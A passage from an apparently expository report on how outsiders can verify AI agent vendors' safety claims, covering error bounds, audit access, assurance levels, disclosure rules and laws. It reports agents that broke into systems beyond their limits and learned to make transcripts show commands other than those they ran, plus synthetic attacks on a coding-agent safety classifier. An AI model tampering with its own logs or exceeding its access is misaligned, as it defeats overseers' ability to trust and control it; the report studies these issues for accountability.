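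The result applies to the version the verifier tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and that it lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes materially. They concede that nobody has agreed on which changes are material. A new underlying model and wider permissions clearly are, but a reworded instruction to the agent may or may not be.

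Repeating the full procedure every few months may be too expensive. A quick check of 300 sessions from the new version would have a 95% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 1%, but only a 26% chance of catching a rise to 0.1%. It would protect customers against a serious rise in errors, but it would not renew the original bound.

### Which access each step needs

| Access | What the verifier uses it for | What is possible without it |
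|---|---|---|
| Logs | Checking the list, drawing the sample and reading sessions | Finding failures through an ordinary customer account, but not estimating how common they are in real use |
| Configuration | Confirming that the tested version, permissions and safeguards match those in use | A result for the sessions in the sample, with no way to tell which later sessions it covers |
| Staff | Learning what the logs leave out, why sessions are missing and what customers had authorised | Reading the sessions, but with more disputes and more undetected gaps |
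| The agent itself | Staging risky situations and testing the safeguards separately | An estimate for ordinary use, but little evidence about rare situations |

The vendor's claim is about what its agent did in past sessions, so a verifier can check most of it without access to the model's internals. Claims about how a model would behave in new situations are harder to check from outside. According to Adan and colleagues, the AEF-1 standard requires at least open-ended query access, meaning evaluators can give the model any questions and tasks they like. Ideally, they would also have access to its internals. The standard also calls for evaluators to have enough computing power and time, and to control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

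Some reviewers get only documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of that report. Such reviewers can find gaps in an argument or claims that the stated evidence doesn't support. If the invented vendor gave them only its audit report, they could recalculate the bound and point out that the sessions came in groups of ten, but they probably wouldn't discover the overnight jobs if the vendor hadn't mentioned them.

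If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in other fields allow. A verifier denied access to the overnight jobs can state that they went unchecked and publish the resulting bound, about 20% for all the agent's work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. They also made the cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

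| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
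| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Evasion techniques that nobody had thought of |

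The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is enough to catch a company that published only its most favourable results. Auditors at AAL-3 can look into anything that concerns them, and AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded company that is trying to cheat.

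Rereading 300 sessions that the vendor supplied would give roughly the assurance of AAL-1, because the verifier would be trusting the vendor's list and logs. The full procedure uses the methods of AAL-2, but it covers one claim about one product, whereas an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's wider practices. The verifier could say that this agent's error rate was below a certain level during a certain quarter, but not that the vendor manages its other products safely.

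The full procedure would catch a vendor that left out its overnight jobs by mistake or chose sessions that made its agent look good, but it might not catch one that forged its logs and matching invoices. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 but were unsure about both.

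### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how much material an outsider may have to get through. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They also received 1.2 million entries, making up more than 70,000 messages and files, from the agents' message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

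OpenAI chose the first set of transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss relevant agents that did something else. After METR noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened its report. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its conclusions would have rested on the set OpenAI first chose.

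The AI agents that did much of the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credit also paid for work on the message board and for experiments. METR took no payment for the investigation.

METR had several doubts about this method. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and people could check only some of them. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that they had missed other errors. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

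The records were not fully reliable either. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small, obvious experiments. A verifier of any capable agent should therefore ask whether the agent can write to its own logs. The invented vendor could reduce this risk by keeping the logs on a system that its agent has no permission to change.

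The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on in advance did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the attackers had got into its systems or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could state in its report whether important material was missing. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions but that they stand by their conclusions.

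In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, within a limited scope, subject to redaction and without verifying the company's fixes.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

METR has more time to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. These terms let METR check whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern, which was outside the scope of its work at OpenAI. Both sides must agree to an extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

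In October 2026, Anthropic also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

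The right to publish matters most when the outsider disagrees with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic didn't use that power, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers can't know how many reviews have been blocked under such terms.

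### Apollo Research's two-week pilot

Apollo Research's pilot with Anthropic was much smaller, and it tested a safeguard instead of investigating an incident. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks on Claude Code's auto mode into records of real coding work. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo then gave Anthropic a number of successful attacks, with recommendations for strengthening auto mode.

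Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The changes lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a held-out set that it never had access to.

Combining the two could overstate the improvement. If the miss rate on the held-out set also started at 12%, the changes Anthropic reports there (about half of the attacks previously missed are now caught, and about 2% of those previously caught are now missed) would lower it to just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. But the company doesn't give the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

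The hypothetical vendor could use this arrangement to test its agent's bulk deletions. An outsider would stage 600 requests, show the vendor the failures from half of them and keep the other half secret for a second test. This would take weeks rather than months and would require little access to customer records. It would measure how the agent handles difficult requests, but not how often customers make them.

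### Cost and the shortage of auditors

If a reader costs $100 an hour, having two people read 3,000 sessions costs $100,000, not including the cost of preparing seeded cases or staging a test. A small vendor may be unable to afford that. An AI reader would be cheaper, but it would probably miss more, which would raise the bound.

Much of the expense of external verification is justified if many customers rely on the result, because each would otherwise have to trust the vendor or pay for its own checks. For an agent that only sorts documents, rereading 300 sessions may be enough. Brundage and colleagues also accept lower assurance levels where an audit error would do less harm, and they expect automation to reduce some costs over time.

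Delay is also a problem. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. A vendor could similarly publish the results of rereading 300 sessions first, labelled with their bound of 1%, while the review of the larger sample continues.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money alone. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority there that the company couldn't revoke. Six people can't follow everything that happens at a large AI developer, so the staffing objection is strong against treating METR as a general regulator, but weaker against using METR or a similar organisation to check one specific claim. The objection about revocable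 authority applies in both cases, because a company can end an inconvenient investigation of any size.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Because Anthropic is itself a company that needs evaluating, its funding creates the conflict of interest that independence rules try to limit. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

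The invented vendor needs less specialised help than a developer of the most advanced models. Judging whether an agent deleted the wrong invoices takes knowledge of office work and the customer's permissions, and accounting or security-testing firms could learn to do it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring such firms together with AI specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. The specialists could then spend their time designing the staged tests and seeded cases.

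### Confidential records and security

The vendor's logs contain its customers' emails and files, which it may have no right to show to outsiders. To address this, the verifier's readers could work on the vendor's premises, on monitored computers and under a confidentiality agreement. Companies considering a merger already use similar "clean teams", small groups of people who see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would give them an unfair advantage.

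Replacing customers' names with codes would also help, as long as each person keeps the same code throughout. If the software deleted the names instead, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had sent a file to its owner or to a stranger. Some customers may still refuse to take part. The verifier should then report what share of all sessions is theirs, because the bound doesn't cover those sessions.

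Confidentiality can also limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgment of that evidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

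This is a smaller problem for a claimed zero error rate. Anyone can recalculate the bound from the numbers of sessions listed, sessions sampled, unsafe cases, disputed cases, and seeded cases that the reviewers found. These counts reveal no customer data or valuable trade secrets, except perhaps the total volume of business, so a vendor would need a better reason than confidentiality to redact them.

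A vendor might object that giving any outsider access creates another way for its secrets to be stolen. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include automated monitoring for unauthorised access to data, escalation of alerts unresolved after 12 hours, and security tests at least once a year. A vendor would have to check these for itself, as it would with any supplier. But companies with more valuable secrets than the invented vendor's have already accepted the risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

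### Proving that a test took place

Technical methods could reduce how much an outsider needs to see. The simplest uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint changes. The vendor could keep its logs and send the verifier only a fingerprint of each day's logs at midnight. It then couldn't rewrite them later without the verifier noticing, though it could still record something false in the first place.

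A processor with hardware attestation can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, using a key that the operator can't extract. The vendor could then show that a particular test program ran on a particular version of its agent and produced a particular result, without handing over the agent or seeing the verifier's test cases. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of this general approach by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial used secure areas of Nvidia processors to hide the model from the testers and the test from the model's developer, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

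Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the stated test took place and gave the stated result. If the vendor had left the overnight jobs off the list, the proof would still confirm a clean result, but only for the sessions listed. A verifier would still have to check the list against invoices and emails, and people would still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

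## What a vendor should disclose, and what rules require

Most customers will never pay for external verification, so they have to judge an agent by what its vendor publishes. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for a company to fill in for each kind of harm before it relies on a clean result. Most of the fields are figures the company already has when the test ends. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

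Both checklists are meant for tests that a company gives a model, but the hypothetical vendor audited real sessions. The table lists ten facts a reader needs to judge the vendor's finding of zero unsafe errors, and shows how far each checklist covers them.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Kaur | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an unsafe action | A narrow definition can leave out serious harm | Yes | Yes |
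| Trial unit | 120,000 clean actions may be only 3,000 sessions | Yes | Partly |
| Exact counts | Nobody can calculate a bound from "0%" alone | Yes | Partly |
| Sampling method | The result covers only the kinds of use in the sample | Partly | No |
| Exclusions | The excluded sessions may be the unsafe ones | No | No |
| System version | Another version or setting may behave differently | Partly | Yes |
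| Detection rate | Reviewers who miss unsafe actions also report zero | Partly | Partly |
| Upper bound | It gives the error rates that the audit can't rule out | Yes | Partly |
| Who paid | An evaluator may soften its findings to win more work | No | No |
| Who could block publication | A vendor with a veto may publish only good results | No | No |

The closest measure to a detection rate in Kaur is how often a test draws out the harm from a model known to be capable of it. This suits a test that has to provoke bad behaviour. In an audit of past sessions, the agent has already acted, and the readers have to recognise whether it behaved well or badly. STREAM covers whether the company compared an automated grader with human graders. That comparison would expose some missed cases, but not those that both the automated grader and the humans overlook.

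Other guidance fills some of the gaps. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the evaluator's relationship with the developer among its minimum disclosures. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a template for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, such as how much computing power and data the evaluators had and whether anyone independent reviewed their work.

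Both checklists also go beyond the ten facts. Under STREAM, a company states which findings would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered them in advance. For example, the invented vendor could have written before its audit that it would withdraw its safety claim if its agent deleted customer data even once. For harms too rare for any feasible test to detect, Kaur wants companies to admit that clean results can't certify the model, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

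### The vendor's statement, rewritten

The vendor's original announcement was that it had found no unsafe actions. With a few invented details added, a full disclosure could read:

> From July to September 2026, we reviewed 3,000 sessions of version 4.2 of our agent, ten chosen at random from each of 300 customers. We found none in which it deleted customer data or disclosed it to outsiders without permission. We did not count other unauthorised actions, such as taking administrative access. We left out scheduled overnight jobs, which make up 20% of use, and ten sessions with crashes or incomplete logs. Our reviewers caught 36 of the 60 unsafe actions we planted to test them, and we estimate that a fifth of unsafe actions do not appear in our logs. Taking these estimates as exact, and assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one customer's sessions, up to 0.58% of sessions like those we reviewed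 could be unsafe (95% confidence). We designed, ran and paid for the review ourselves. No outsider checked it, and our management could have withheld the result. It was our only review of this version.

A reader can recalculate the 0.58% from the figures in the statement. At a million sessions a day, 800,000 of them outside the overnight jobs, up to about 4,600 of those 800,000 could be unsafe. Customers who worry about administrative access or run most of their work overnight can also see immediately that the audit doesn't help them.

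The reader still has to take the vendor's word for the counts, the reason for each exclusion and the claim that there was no other review.

### What government guidance covers

No guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, directly covers this kind of audit. In January 2026, it opened a draft on automated benchmarks for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers tests that give a model a fixed set of tasks and score the answers by machine. Its voluntary practices include analysing uncertainty, sharing the details of the evaluation and qualifying any claims based on it.

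According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. When an audit finds no unsafe errors, only the confidence interval is useful, because the estimated standard error is also zero and a vendor could publish "0% ± 0%".

The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls this a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluations of agents. The researchers had reread agents' transcripts from a customer-service test and found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not show. Outsiders with transcripts can apply their own definition of an error. A vendor can rarely publish real customers' sessions, but it could release transcripts of staged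 tests on dummy data.

Guidance on agents is less specific. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed in October, covers agents, but it gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU). It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An agent's unsafe-action rate falls into at least two of those categories. The newest draft on NIST's list, open for comment until February 2027, is about how much AI helps people carry out a task.

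The US government has at least published a definition that vendors could borrow. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as a significant, uninstructed action that compromises the operator's stated or implied policies, controls or security measures. This is wider than the invented vendor's definition, because taking administrative access could count even if the agent deleted nothing.

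But the definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a vendor that used it would have to count successful attacks, such as prompt injections, separately. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary.

### How much companies publish

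In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. None of the documents gave the information about related trials needed to interpret such a rate. Nine documents are a small sample, and Kaur plans to publish the full review separately.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in those results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. No result for an agent included the evaluation's plan or its limits.

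In 180 cases, both the developer and a third party had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers disclosed none of the basic settings, while the third parties disclosed 16.6% of them on average.

These figures don't measure the quality of safety audits. The collection also covers capability scores, and when the result is zero errors, a missing setting matters less than a missing test count. More relevantly, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Even so, when only one party has reported a score, another might have obtained a noticeably different one.

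The most common disclosure problem with AI agents is that companies publish no safety results for them. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents and asked the companies to correct their findings. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

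Some companies disclose that a test took place but not what it found. HubSpot, which sells business software, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Their index describes products as of the end of 2025, so some vendors may have published more since then. The vendor whose zeros this report has examined most closely is also among the most open, since its Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety categories.

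Even detailed reports leave out facts that could change their conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the STREAM reporting standard. All three companies failed to meet the same seven of its 23 criteria, including giving an example question and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong.

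OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, but did not clearly explain that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report would have concluded that the newer model was no more capable of giving dangerous help. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI clearly explained its changes for another test in the same report, so it could have done so here.

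### Laws and codes in December 2026

The EU, California and New York have the most developed rules on what AI developers must test and publish.

| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act | Required, with exceptions | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
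| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | A general safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Much the same as in California |

The safety chapter of the EU code covers developers of the most capable models. Those that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. Appendix 3 of the chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that results under test conditions hold in real conditions. In the example of the invented vendor, the overnight jobs made that assumption doubtful.

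The EU's AI Office receives the full report, including the methods. The public summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. Developers that don't sign the code of practice, as Meta chose not to in 2025, still have to evaluate their models under the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

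SB 53 covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to publish the number of trials or a confidence bound.

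SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The ban could cover a misleading claim of zero unsafe errors, but only if the harm were large enough to fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is framed in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

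New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The amended act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

None of these rules would apply to the invented vendor, which sells an agent to businesses and doesn't develop frontier models. Even a company covered by the rules could publish an unsafe-action rate of zero without disclosing any of the ten facts, as long as the claim concerned ordinary errors such as deleted records.

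International commitments are looser. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web, the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with independent assessments where feasible. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that safety advocates considered this draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

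The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A company that passes such a test can advertise the fact, but customers can't find out what the test measured.

### Accuracy claims under consumer protection law

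Consumer protection law covers vendors that the AI laws leave out, because it applies to what a company tells its customers about any product. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Most states have similar laws.

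Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement produced by an AI model). The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

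By Kaur's figures, a company would need 299,572 independent trials with no errors to support an error rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Each trial here would be a summary that a competent person had checked against the patient's record. This doesn't prove that Pieces lacked the evidence, but it shows how much checking the claim would require.

Under the settlement, when Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. Texas thus treated disclosure and outside verification as substitutes. They are not equivalent for an error rate this low, because a customer who knows the method still can't tell whether the company applied it honestly.

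In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those images, not on millions of faces as it claimed. Counting the copies as separate faces is like counting ten sessions from one customer as ten independent trials.

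The resulting order bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. The company must also document the tests, including the number of images and the number of different people in them. A reader could use these two numbers to judge how much the images repeat the same people.

Both cases ended in settlements that bind only the two companies, so no court decided how much evidence a company needs to claim a very low error rate. But the same laws could apply to the invented vendor's original announcement. A customer could reasonably understand "an unsafe-action rate of zero" to cover the agent's overnight jobs, and the vendor knew that its audit hadn't covered them.

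### Objections to disclosure

Some of these details would help attackers. ISED recommends withholding dangerous test material and successful attack methods. It also recommends withholding most test questions, because they lose their value if developers train models on them. Few of the ten facts fall into these groups. For example, an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of sessions or from who paid for the audit.

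Disclosing the detection rate takes more care. It is fairly harmless to publish that the reviewers caught 36 of 60 planted actions, but publishing that they missed every deletion inside a script would show a dishonest user how to hide one. The vendor could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown by type of action to a verifier. Under a similar arrangement in STREAM, a company gives sensitive details to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report.

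Trade secrets justify even less secrecy. The vendor can say that overnight jobs make up 20% of use without revealing how many jobs it runs, and can name the version it tested without publishing the agent's instructions. A verifier would still need those instructions, the list of sessions, the logs and the planted cases. Brundage and colleagues propose dividing whole audits the same way: the public gets a summary or redacted report, and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. When an outsider runs the test, ISED adds the developer as a third audience, because the developer needs the details of each weakness to fix it.

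The most serious problem is that disclosure can penalise candid vendors. A customer who compares the rewritten statement with a rival's claim of "no unsafe actions found" sees a possible rate of 0.58% beside an apparent zero, and may buy the rival's product. But the rival may have read only 30 sessions, in which case its true rate could be as high as 9.5%, even if its staff recognised every unsafe action.

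Customers can correct for this by counting each missing fact against the vendor. If a vendor doesn't state how many sessions it checked, its claim supports no bound on its agent's rate of unsafe errors. Large customers can also ask every bidder for the same ten facts, so that no vendor has to be the first to volunteer them. Public comparisons would help smaller customers. Reuel and colleagues have built a tool that shows which details each published result omits, without grading the company.

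Vendors may also fear that lawyers will use an honest account of an audit's weaknesses against them. That could happen, particularly if a vendor admitted a weakness and didn't fix it. But in the Pieces and IntelliVision cases, the authorities objected to confident claims they thought the companies couldn't support. The rewritten statement would have been much harder to attack on that ground than the original.

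*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also warns of "safetywashing", in which companies publish information that makes them look safe but does little to improve safety. A vendor could fill in all ten items with invented counts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared what three developers publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning. It has the same limit because it could assess only public documents, and it recommends repeating the comparison with evaluators who have deeper access.

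The most important items to give a verifier are therefore those that outsiders can't check: the full list of sessions, the reason for each exclusion and any earlier audits of the same version. A vendor that can't afford a verifier can at least publish its definition, sample size and exclusion rules before the audit starts. Customers could then compare the final report with the plan, and would notice if a planned audit never produced a report.
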